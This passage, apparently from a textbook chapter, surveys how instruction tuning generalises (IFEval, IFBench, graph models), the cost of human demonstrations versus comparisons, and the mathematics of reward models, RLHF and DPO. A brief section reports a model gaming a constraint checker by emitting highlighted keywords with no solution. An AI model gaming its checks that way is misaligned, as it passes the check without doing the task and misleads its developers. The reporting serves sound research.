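To see what the models had learned instead, Kung and Peng compared them with random guessing among the permitted labels. Guessing scored 42.6% on the classification tasks. The untuned model scored 12.8%, largely because only 27% of its outputs were permitted labels. After training on one item per task, 97% of its outputs were permitted labels and its score rose to 43%. Nearly all of this 30-point improvement could therefore have come from learning to produce a permitted label. With 200 items per task, the score reached 52%, so the model did eventually learn more than the format.

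Format also explains part of T0's poor result on the same benchmark. T0 scored 34.0% on classification, worse than guessing. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the permitted labels, it scored 51.3%, compared with 47.1% for Tk-Instruct under the same restriction.

These experiments don't show that the models ignored the task. When Kung and Peng removed a definition, the prompt still contained two worked examples, and a model can often infer the task from those. FLAN's prompts had no such examples, and removing its instructions from training lowered its scores considerably. A model can also use instructions that contributed little to its training, as the answer-only model of Hewitt and colleagues did. Kung and Peng found that Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, relied on definitions when writing free text. Its score on such tasks fell from 44.4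 to 34.8 without them.

Some training examples give a model little practice in using the instruction, because the same answer would suit several different requests. "Three people died in the flood" could answer a question about a news report, summarise it, or state its most important fact. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, propose a way to measure this. For each training example, a language model reads the input, such as the news report, and writes four other instructions that a user might give about it, without seeing the answer. Another model then calculates how probable the answer is under each instruction. For an instruction i, an input m and an answer y, the score is

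TSS = log p(y | i, m) − log [ (p(y | i₁, m) + … + p(y | i₄, m)) / 4 ]

where i₁ to i₄ are the alternatives. Suppose the sentence about the flood has a probability of 0.02 under its real instruction and 0.01 on average under the others. The score is then log 2, or 0.69. If the real instruction is to translate the report into French, a French answer might have the same probability of 0.02 but an average of only 0.00001 under the alternatives, for a score of 7.6.

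Kadasi and colleagues scored the examples in three instruction datasets and trained small models, of about a billion parameters or fewer, on the highest-scoring ones. Selecting examples this way improved results when the training budget was tight, especially when they kept only a small fraction of the data. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning with questions like multiple-choice science problems, so it is still unclear whether the selected examples also make a model follow instructions more closely.

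### Rewording and unfamiliar kinds of change

Like the models trained on Sokoban with an unchanging prompt, language models that read graphs can fail when the wording of an instruction changes. These graph models answer questions about networks, such as research papers linked by citations. Another neural network converts the graph into a series of vectors, which the language model receives with a written instruction. Developers typically use one instruction template per task for both training and testing.

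Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, took six such models and changed the instructions in four ways:

- They rephrased the instruction without changing the task.
- They replaced the category names with broader ones.
- They reversed the task, by asking for the least probable category.
- They replaced the task with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about ducks planning a concert in the park.

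Rephrasing reduced overall accuracy by between 2% and 40% of its original value, depending on the model. On one dataset, InstructGLM's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 39.2%. The two models least affected by rephrasing, LLaGA and GOFA, also hardly responded to changes in meaning. When the task was reversed, they still gave the original label for about 97% of the items they had classified correctly before. They also continued to classify papers when the prompt was about ducks. Their stability under rephrasing therefore partly reflected how little the wording influenced their answers.

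Additional tuning on varied instructions helped only with the kinds of variation it included. The team retrained LLaGA with ten rephrased and ten relabelled templates, keeping the amount of training data the same. Accuracy with new category names rose from about 16% to 90%. But LLaGA became slightly worse at reversed tasks, and it now classified papers in response to every irrelevant sentence. GraphGPT, the other retrained model, also became worse in both respects.

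These results do not extend to general chatbots. Zhang and colleagues described the same kind of graph to GPT-3.5 in ordinary text. Rephrasing did not reduce its accuracy on average, and it stopped giving the original label in about 90% of reversed cases. GPT-3.5 had trained on a far wider range of instructions, but it also received the graph in a form that is easier for a language model to use. The graph models were still more accurate on the original task, so narrow tuning had improved their performance on one instruction while making them worse at responding to others.

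### Instructions that conflict with a familiar task

General models have a similar problem when an instruction contradicts what they usually do with an input. Besides using multiple-choice questions, Farajidizaji and Raina tested this by asking Qwen3.5 models to report the opposite of a text's sentiment and to give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They again counted only items that the model had answered correctly under normal instructions.

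The 0.8-billion-parameter model ignored the instruction to reverse the sentiment in 94% to 98% of these cases, depending on the dataset, while the 27-billion-parameter model ignored it in 2% to 9%. Larger models did not always do better. On one arithmetic dataset, the 27-billion-parameter model failed to double the answer 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

Wording mattered most for models of intermediate size. Farajidizaji and Raina phrased each conflicting instruction in three ways. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model ignored the instruction 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three phrasings. It must have followed at least one phrasing nearly always and ignored at least one other nearly always, so a test with a single phrasing could have greatly overstated or understated how often the model follows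 such instructions.

The experiments covered one family of models, with reasoning mode switched off. For sentiment and multiple-choice questions, the researchers read the answer directly from the probabilities of the first output token. A model that can work out the usual answer before replying may be better at replacing it.

### Constraints that a program can check

Besides saying what an answer should contain, users set conditions on its form, such as a maximum length. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the most widely used test of these conditions. IFEval has 541 prompts, each combining an ordinary request with one or more of 25 types of constraint. A prompt may ask for at least 400 words, no commas, or a title in double angle brackets. A short program checks each constraint, so the test needs neither human labellers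 nor an AI judge.

For the strict score, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. This can unfairly fail an email that ends with the required phrase in bold, because the added asterisks prevent a match. The loose score also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination. But this sometimes passes an answer that broke the rule, since removing a line can bring an overlong text under its word limit. In 2023, GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring, and PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, did so in 43.1%.

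LIMA's advice does not hold on at least one test, IFEval. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared small, carefully selected training sets with the full data. Selection improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full data gave better results on IFEval. The paper attributes this to constraint following, which depends on training data that covers enough kinds of instruction.

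Since IFEval's 25 constraints are public, developers can also train on them directly. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 58 constraints that IFEval lacks (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). One requires two statements for every question, and another requires a French word at fixed intervals. The researchers attached these constraints to 300 real user requests that had never been published. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. After supervised fine-tuning alone, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 72.8 on IFEval and 20.7 on IFBench. After its full training, it scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench.

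Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. That is probably true, but they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench on purpose, so the gap between the scores reflects difficulty as well as newness. Their training experiments isolate newness better. They used reinforcement learning, with a program that checked whether each answer met its constraints, and varied which constraints the model practised:

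- A model that had practised a limit of 20 to 40 sentences, and similar ranges for other constraints, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one that had practised the tested range. A wider range that included the tested one worked at least as well as the tested range itself.
- Leaving out all constraints on capital letters, or all those on format, barely affected the IFEval score. Leaving out length or keywords lowered it more.
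- Practising up to five or six constraints at once helped, even though the test prompts contained at most three.

The ability to follow some types of constraint therefore transfers partly to other types. *VerIF* (2025) likewise found that after reinforcement learning on five types of constraint, scores also rose on most of the other types in IFEval.

This training raised one Tülu 3 model's score on IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6, but lowered its score on a test of general answer quality from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked to solve a problem about flower prices while including certain keywords and highlighting some sections, one model produced a long string of highlighted keywords and no solution. A program that checks only the constraints will reward such an answer.

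Scores have risen a good deal since then. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% on IFEval in 2026, the highest of 64 models, and at 76.5% on *IFBench*. The site ranks Hermes 3 70B first on IFBench with 81.2%, which is hard to believe for a model from 2024. According to Ai2, the institute behind IFBench, progress has been uneven and new frontier models still do not always do well on the test. IFEval scores now differ little among the best models, and a high score is weak evidence that a model will follow a new kind of constraint.

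### How well tuning carries over to each kind of newness

A new language is harder to assess than the other changes, since InstructGPT's French story is a single example. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) describes a machine-translated Finnish version of IFEval. The model it evaluates was tuned for English and Finnish, so the test does not measure transfer to a language absent from tuning. Translation can also change how hard a constraint is. Finnish often uses one word where English uses several ("talossani" means "in my house"), which makes a minimum word count harder to reach and a maximum easier to stay within.

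| What is new | Example | How well tuning carries over | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another, after training on other types of task | Often well, but better when similar tasks were in training. Some of the gain comes from learning the answer format. | Wei and colleagues; He and colleagues; Kung and Peng |
| Wording | The same classification task in different words | Well for GPT-3.5. Models tuned on one template lost 2% to 40% of their accuracy. | Zhang and colleagues |
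| Constraint | Two statements for every question | Partly. Qwen3.5-27B scores 95.0% on IFEval and 76.5% on IFBench, which is also harder. | Pyatkin and colleagues; LLM Stats |
| Language | A French request to a model tuned mostly on English | It can work, but one example does not show how reliably. | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Conflict with a familiar task | Giving the opposite of a text's sentiment | Badly in the smallest models and mostly well at 27 billion parameters. In between, it depends heavily on the phrasing. | Farajidizaji and Raina |

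## The time and money a demonstration and a comparison cost

A developer who wants a model to handle many kinds of instruction has to pay for many kinds of example, so the price of each example matters. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels and timed how long people took to write demonstrations and make comparisons.

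### Timing the same people at both jobs

Wu and colleagues cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, roughly a page and a half. Labellers read a passage and then either wrote a summary of at most 128 tokens, as a demonstration, or chose the better of two summaries written by the model, as a comparison. The team trained the labellers, paid them by the hour and had the same people do both tasks. The team estimated that labellers took 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries.

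A demonstration therefore took 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 minutes, and a single comparison took 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 minutes, which is 38% less. The difference would be larger if the labeller did not have to read the passage in both cases.

The team usually asked for three comparisons on each passage so that they shared the reading time. Each comparison took 2.3 minutes in total, including about 0.8 minutes for its third of the reading.

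| Job | Reading | Writing or comparing | Total | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 2.5 min | 4.0 min | 6.5 min | 9 |
| One comparison | 2.5 min | 1.5 min | 4.0 min | 15 |
| One of three comparisons on a passage, calculated | 0.8 min | 1.5 min | 2.3 min | 26 |
| One of three comparisons on a passage, measured | | | 1.8 min | 33 |

The measured time was even shorter than the calculated time. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the three comparisons typically covered every pairing of only three summaries, so a labeller saw each summary twice and did not have to study it from scratch the second time. As with InstructGPT's rankings, the choices also overlap.

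Much of the time saved comes from labellers reading each passage only once for several comparisons. If they had also written three summaries of each passage, a demonstration would have taken 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 minutes, about twice as long as a comparison instead of nearly three times as long. The team briefly tried collecting several summaries of the same passage, but stopped because the summaries were too similar.

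These timings are only for summarising fiction. Labellers also tended to work through the opening passages of a book in order, so they knew the story so far, which probably shortened both jobs.

### Longer material

Passages were only the lowest level of the task. The model's summaries of 10 to 13 passages became the text for a further summary, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Wu and colleagues report similar results at every level, and say that a demonstration generally took 10 to 15 minutes, as did a set of three comparisons. These times are too long for single passages, so they probably describe the higher levels, where labellers worked on summaries of summaries. Each comparison therefore took 3.3 to 5 minutes, again about a third of the time for a demonstration.

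A simple formula shows what the saving depends on. Let r be the time to read the source text, w the time to write an answer, c the time to compare two answers, and k the number of comparisons that share one reading. Then

time per demonstration ÷ time per comparison = (r + w) ÷ (r/k + c)

For the passages, the ratio is 1.6 when k is 1 and 2.8 when k is 3. When reading takes far longer than writing and each comparison needs its own reading, the ratio approaches 1 and the saving almost disappears.

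Whole books are close to this extreme. Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read one and a little over an hour to write the summary. Even if choosing between two summaries took no time, a single comparison would save only about 8% of the time needed for a demonstration. Using one reading for many judgements helps a great deal. To evaluate the finished models, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 books, write a summary, and then rate summaries from several models. They avoided whole books in training because summarising one took over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

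### The parts of the cost that a comparison avoids

| Part of the cost | In a demonstration | In a comparison | Does a comparison avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The instruction and any source text | The same, plus at least two answers | No, but several comparisons can share the source text |
| Thinking | Deciding what a good answer contains | Deciding which differences matter | Partly |
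| Writing | The whole answer | Nothing | Yes |
| Checking | The writer's own claims | The claims in both answers | No, and there may be more to check |
| Expertise | Enough to produce a correct answer | Enough to tell which answer is better | Only if a non-expert can see the difference |
| Management | Hiring, training, instructions and review | The same, plus producing answers with a current model | No |

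Writing is the only part of the work that a comparison removes entirely. Writing time is hard to separate from thinking time, but the book timings allow a rough estimate. The longest summary allowed was about 95 words, which would take under two and a half minutes to type at 40 words a minute. So at least a minute and a half of the four minutes was probably spent deciding what to write or revising it. At the same speed, one of the 334-token answers that LIMA's team wrote would take about six minutes to type.

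Reviewing demonstrations and comparisons adds labour. In Wu and colleagues' project, a second labeller often gave detailed feedback on finished work, and the first could respond. The figures of 6.5 and 4 minutes do not include the second labeller's time.

Expertise could have a much larger effect, because it changes the wage. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist earns $100 an hour and an ordinary labeller earns $20. At the speeds in the book project, the specialist's demonstration costs $10.83. A comparison costs $6.67 if the specialist makes it and $1.33 if the ordinary labeller can. A demonstration therefore costs 1.6 times as much as a comparison when the specialist does both, and eight times as much when the ordinary labeller does the comparison. The difference in cost thus depends on whether people can judge work that they could not do themselves.

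### Recognising an answer one could not write

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, Lambert argues that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, and calls this one of the core intuitions behind the method. Lambert goes further in *Lecture 8* (2026), saying that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it. In the lecture's example, two different models each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and someone who has never written a poem can still prefer one of them.

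A plausible reason for the difference is that a writer has to produce a good text and get every part of it right, while a labeller making a comparison only has to judge texts the model has already written. The labeller may be able to choose on the basis of a single visible fault, and does not need to know what the best possible answer would be.

If judging answers is easier than writing them, the same person can make more comparisons than demonstrations in an hour, and a developer can hire people with less training. Comparisons might even allow a model to become better than its labellers, who can demonstrate only what they can write but could keep choosing the better of two answers that none of them could have written.

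The book timings support only the claim about speed. Wu and colleagues used the same trained labellers for both jobs, so their results do not show that less skilled people could have done the comparing. Lambert supports the broader claim with intuition and examples rather than measurements. That claim is most convincing for tasks like the poem, where the only standard is the reader's preference.

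### When judging takes as much work as writing

Wu and colleagues started their project from a case where the argument fails: training a model to summarise an entire sub-field of scientific research. A person would probably need a huge amount of time and expertise to write such a summary, and just as much to evaluate one. A labeller could check something easier instead, such as whether each sentence is accurate. But an accurate summary can still miss the most important findings, and a model trained on the easier check would learn to pass that check.

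Factual answers raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how the company Skywork AI had people check existing comparisons to train reward models. Annotators had to use a search engine whenever a task involved checking facts. Such a comparison includes research, possibly more than a demonstration would, because a judge has to check whatever the model has claimed in both answers, while a writer can keep to facts that they know or can easily look up.

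For code, the annotators had a language model run the program and verify that it worked. This finds many errors quickly, but only for the inputs someone thinks to try. Two long programs may pass the same tests but handle a rare case differently, and a judge may have to read both in detail to find the difference. An experienced programmer might write a short function faster than they could find a subtle mistake in someone else's.

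A mathematical proof is similar, because one false step can invalidate it. If a judge notices a false step early in one proof and the other is sound, the comparison is quick. If both look right, the judge has to follow every line of two proofs, while the author of a demonstration writes only one. Checking the conclusion is not enough, since a faulty proof can reach a true one.

Liu and colleagues also report evidence against hiring less expert judges. Their annotators were not experts in every kind of mathematics and programming problem, and for some prompts, people without specialist knowledge could not easily tell which answer was better. The team concluded that language models with tools were the only practical option for those prompts unless it paid for experts. If choosing the better answer takes an expert, a comparison no longer saves on wages, only on writing.

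A comparison can be difficult even when no fact is in dispute. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, point out that one answer is rarely better than the other in every respect. The labeller may have to weigh a more complete answer against a clearer one. Liu and colleagues found many pairs with hardly any difference between the answers. In some, the user had asked a vague question and both answers asked for clarification in slightly different words. When annotators could not decide, the team discarded the pair, and the time spent on it added to the cost of the pairs that remained.

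Judging is therefore easier than writing when the labeller can see a fault in one answer, or when the choice depends on the labeller's taste. It loses much of its advantage when both answers look right and correctness matters. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so comparing their answers probably takes more work. Some labellers will skip that work and choose the answer that sounds more confident, which takes only seconds. A short time per comparison can mean either that the choice was easy or that the labeller didn't check the answers.

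### Later timings of comparisons

More recent studies report very different times.

| Task | Date | Who judged | Time per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of short passages from novels (Wu and colleagues) | 2021 | Trained labellers | 4 min alone, 1.8 min in sets of three |
| Existing public pairs of many kinds, with AI tools allowed (Liu and colleagues) | 2025 | Fewer than 20 trained annotators | 10 seconds to 5 min |
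| Long answers to hard questions about a document (CH-Wang and colleagues) | December 2025 | Four annotators | 7 min (419 seconds) |
| Replies in short conversations (He, Qi and colleagues) | July 2026 | 32 professional annotators | Just under 1 min |

CH-Wang and colleagues deliberately made their task difficult. They had GPT-4.1 write questions that called for reasoning, synthesis or subjective judgement about restaurant and shop reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B then wrote two long answers to each question. Annotators had to read the question and both answers carefully, with the source document beside them.

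In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave annotators much lighter material, conversations of three to five turns. The annotators decided which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, and could call them equal. Helpfulness judgments took 57 seconds on average and harmlessness judgments 56, with medians of 47 and 48. The team removed idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, which excludes breaks but may also exclude some silent reading, and an employer would normally pay for both.

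The hard questions took more than seven times as long as the short conversations. In the book project, a demonstration took at most 3.6 times as long as a comparison. The choice of task can therefore affect labour costs more than the choice between demonstrations and comparisons. The three later studies did not time people writing answers to the same instructions, so they cannot show how much a comparison saved.

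### Asking for reasons as well as a choice

If reading and thinking take up most of a comparison, a developer may be able to get more feedback from each one for little extra time. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the stretches of text they liked or disliked in both answers, tick reasons from a list, and then choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a choice alone. The team left out unusually long and short times to reduce the effect of breaks.

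Annotators marked about five spans in each answer, so the extra 36 seconds come to only three or four seconds per span. They must have done much of the marking during reading they were doing anyway. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators were already working out their reasons to choose an answer, and that recording them added little effort.

Another way to ask annotators for their reasons is to show them a replay of their own actions after each judgement and have them explain their thinking aloud. When He and colleagues did this, it added an average of 4.6 minutes for helpfulness and 5.1 minutes for harmlessness, about five times as long as the judgement itself.

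CH-Wang and colleagues used the marked spans to make training data. The Llama model fixed the disliked spans in its answer one at a time, from left to right. The researchers paired each new version with the one before it and treated the later version as better in training. Answers had an average of 4.7 disliked spans, so two marked answers could yield 9.4 such pairs, plus one from the annotator's own choice between the answers. An ordinary comparison yields one pair, so the method was more than nine times as fast per pair.

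The team warns against simply counting pairs, and its results support the warning. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on different kinds of pairs and had four people compare the resulting models' answers. It then calculated Elo scores, which rate each model by its wins and losses in these comparisons.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 |
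| Step-by-step rewrites, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Step-by-step rewrites, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

Using nearly five times as many rewrites added only 14 points, a difference well within the margin of error. Pairs from rewrites gave a much better result than the same number of ordinary comparisons. The content of the pairs seems to have mattered more than their number, so cheaper pairs are not necessarily better value.

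The 169-point gap between ordinary comparisons and the full set of rewrites corresponds to a win rate of about 73% on the usual Elo scale. The gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 247 points, because the scores rest on 263 human judgements covering 40 prompts. The models trained on rewrites had also first had supervised fine-tuning on the fully corrected answers. Models given only that fine-tuning scored 1377, no better than the original model, so it probably doesn't explain the gain by itself.

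Marking spans falls between choosing an answer and writing one. The expert highlights a fault, and the model rewrites the answer. Experts could also edit the answer directly, but CH-Wang and colleagues say that this often takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to do at scale.

### What a comparison costs in money

Public prices are harder to interpret than times. One precise figure is $0.67 per comparison, from Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They calculated it to have a human price to set against the cost of AI labels. In 2023, Google Cloud's annotation service charged between $90 and $129 to classify 1,000 units of text, each 50 words long. The midpoint is about $0.11 per unit. In the summarisation task, a Reddit post and two summaries of it came to 304 words on average, so

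304 ÷ 50 × $0.11 = $0.67

The price was for classifying texts, and Lee and colleagues did not pay it for comparisons. It depends only on the number of words, so comparing two short proofs would cost the same as comparing two summaries of a Reddit post of the same length as the proofs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the difference in pay between experts and crowdworkers.

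Liu and colleagues estimate from their own project that each pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. This is closer to a real price, but it was kept low because the answers already existed in public datasets, language models checked many of the factual ones in advance, and some of the researchers annotated without pay. Since no pair took more than five minutes or cost more than $0.70, the slowest ones cost at most $8.40 per hour of work. A developer could not expect to hire specialists at that rate.

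The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the estimated prices, these would cost between $8,000 and $80,000. For other developers' budgets, Liu and colleagues assume a price of $0.50 per pair, so $50,000 would buy 100,000 human-checked pairs.

Commercial contracts are larger. Lambert's lecture gives about $500,000 as typical for human data delivered in several batches, although *Preference Data* uses the same sum as an example of a smaller contract. Neither gives the number of comparisons, so the price per comparison is unknown. If such a contract delivered 100,000 comparisons, each would cost $5. If the buyer had to discard a quarter of them, each remaining comparison would cost $6.67.

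According to Lambert, a typical contract for preference data might run for six weeks with a delivery every week. The buyer and the supplier use the first weeks to refine the instructions, and the buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. The aim is for the data to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Before the contract starts, the buyer has to find a supplier and agree on detailed instructions. The buyer also has to book work in high-demand fields, such as mathematics and programming, weeks ahead.

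Demonstrations are also easier to schedule than comparisons, an advantage that the labeller's time per item doesn't measure. The answers being compared should come from the model in training or a close relative, so the developer needs a working model and a training system ready when the labellers start. Demonstrations for instruction tuning are used on a base model and don't depend on its current output, so Lambert describes buying them as less of a rush.

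None of these sums is the price of an expert-written answer, which a developer would need to test the claim about "expert demonstrations". The question now matters mainly for problems at the limit of what models can do, because model-written data is far cheaper for other problems, as Lambert notes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*. Problems at that limit are likely to need the most expensive writers, and also judges with nearly the same expertise. The 38% saving that Wu and colleagues measured on page-long passages of fiction is weak evidence about what either would cost.

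## Turning comparisons into a training signal

A comparison records only that a person chose one answer over another, but training needs a number to minimise, as it does with demonstrations. Researchers obtain one by assuming that every answer has a hidden score and that people usually choose the answer with the higher score.

### From choices to scores

The standard version of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers A and B to the same instruction have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

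P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)) is the logistic function, which turns any difference d into a probability between 0 and 1. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

Suppose A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gives A a 73% chance. The loss for a reward model is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice that the person made:

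loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. This is again maximum likelihood, applied to choices instead of tokens.

| Score of A minus score of B | Chance that a person prefers A | Loss if they choose A | Loss if they choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

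Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The strength of the push equals the probability the reward model gave the opposite choice. In the example, that is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if they chose B, so surprising choices change the scores most.

The reward model is itself a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned GPT-3, removed the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the model to output a single number instead. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the full-size InstructGPT, because it saved compute and training larger reward models could be unstable.

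Scores also predict choices between pairs of answers that nobody has compared. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, A's score is 2 higher than C's, and people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. The formula cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Bradley-Terry also doesn't allow for ties. Developers often discard pairs of similar quality, as the Llama 3 team did. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added near-ties to the training data for translation and summarisation, and ordinary DPO did worse. Performance no longer dropped when they replaced Bradley-Terry with older formulas that give ties their own probability. One of these assumes that people notice a difference in scores only when it exceeds a threshold. With the threshold used in the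 paper, people would prefer A in the example 48% of the time and B 11% of the time, and would call the rest ties.

### Scores without a fixed zero

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 predict the same choices as 1.2 and 0.2. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same number to the score of every answer to an instruction changes neither the predicted choices nor the model that RLHF should ideally produce.

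Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. This single shift does not calibrate each instruction separately, so an answer that scores 0 may be worse than a person's answer to one instruction and better than a person's answer to another. The lack of a consistent zero across instructions does not harm training, but a developer cannot tell from a score alone whether an answer is good enough to show to a user.

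### The objective of RLHF

Once the reward model is ready, RLHF searches for a language model p that makes the following quantity as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) ÷ p_ref(y | x)]

Here x is an instruction, y is an answer generated by p, and p_ref is the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p has moved from the reference model. The constant β sets how strongly the training penalizes this movement. If an answer scores 1.2 and p makes it 20 times as probable as the reference model does, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3, which reduces the answer's score to about 0.9.

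*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. Wu and colleagues saw the first problem in their book project, when a model began to favour summaries that opened with a name followed by "reflects". They therefore started each round of reinforcement learning from their latest supervised model, instead of the previous round's result, and measured the penalty from that supervised model too.

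The reward model scores only finished text, and text consists of separate tokens, so the training algorithm can't adjust an answer smoothly towards a higher score. It has to sample answers and make the higher-scoring ones more probable. Early RLHF mostly used PPO, an algorithm that needs an additional model to estimate the expected score. Later projects often chose simpler algorithms that save memory by omitting this model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains.

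### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO by starting from the same objective and asking which language model would be best if the scores were already known.

Changing the sign of the objective and dividing it by β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log [p(y | x) ÷ p_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y) ÷ β

The score can move inside the logarithm, because r ÷ β is the logarithm of exp(r ÷ β). The expression becomes

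log [p(y | x) ÷ (p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) ÷ β))]

The quantity below the division sign is not yet a probability, since its values for all possible answers don't add up to one. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper language model:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

The expression to minimise is now log [p(y | x) ÷ p*(y | x)] − log Z(x). The first term, averaged over answers sampled from p, is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical. The term log Z(x) does not depend on p. So the best model is p*, whose probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by an amount that grows with the score.

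Suppose the reference model finds A and B equally probable and A scores one point more. When β is 1, p* produces A 2.7 times as often as B, which matches the labellers' 73% preference for A. When β is 0.1, it produces A about 22,000 times as often. With a small β, a modest majority among labellers can therefore lead to a model that almost never gives the minority's answer.

Nobody can calculate p* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁸⁸ possible answers of 40 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the equation for the score:

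r(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) ÷ p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same instruction. Z(x) depends on the instruction but not the answer, so β log Z(x) is the same in both scores and cancels in the difference. More generally, adding the same amount to every score for an instruction doesn't change the predicted choices.

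Putting the difference into the reward-model loss, and replacing the unknown p* with the model in training, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [p(chosen | x) ÷ p_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [p(rejected | x) ÷ p_ref(rejected | x)])

The loss is easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to any text. Suppose training has made the chosen answer about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable, a log-ratio of −3. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The logistic function turns this into 62%, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

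Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47, even though the chosen answer has also become less probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so the lost probability may go to answers that nobody compared.

As with a reward model, pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method, which raised the probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one without this weighting, could make a model's text degenerate.

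In the DPO paper's film-review experiment, where a classifier supplied the true scores, DPO reached higher scores than PPO at any given distance from the reference model, even when PPO used the classifier's scores directly. The experiment used a small model, GPT-2, and a simple task. DPO's derivation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices and that training finds the exact optimum. With limited data, DPO and RLHF can produce different models, because RLHF scores new answers throughout training while basic DPO trains only on the pairs in its dataset.

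### How much information a comparison carries

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. If the reward model correctly gives one answer a 73% chance of being chosen, the person's choice supplies 0.84 bits on average. At 95%, it supplies only 0.29. Some labelling projects ask people how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points. An eight-point rating could carry up to three bits, but developers have typically reduced these ratings to a plain choice before training the reward model.

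The less probable a demonstration is under the model, the more information it carries. If the answer "It is Jupiter" has a probability of 0.004 before training, it carries about 8 bits. Wu and colleagues estimate that a comparison carries less than one bit and a demonstration potentially thousands. Thousands of bits is close to the maximum for their shortest summaries. A text of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 2,000 bits if every token is equally likely, but ordinary text carries fewer because a trained model can predict much of it.

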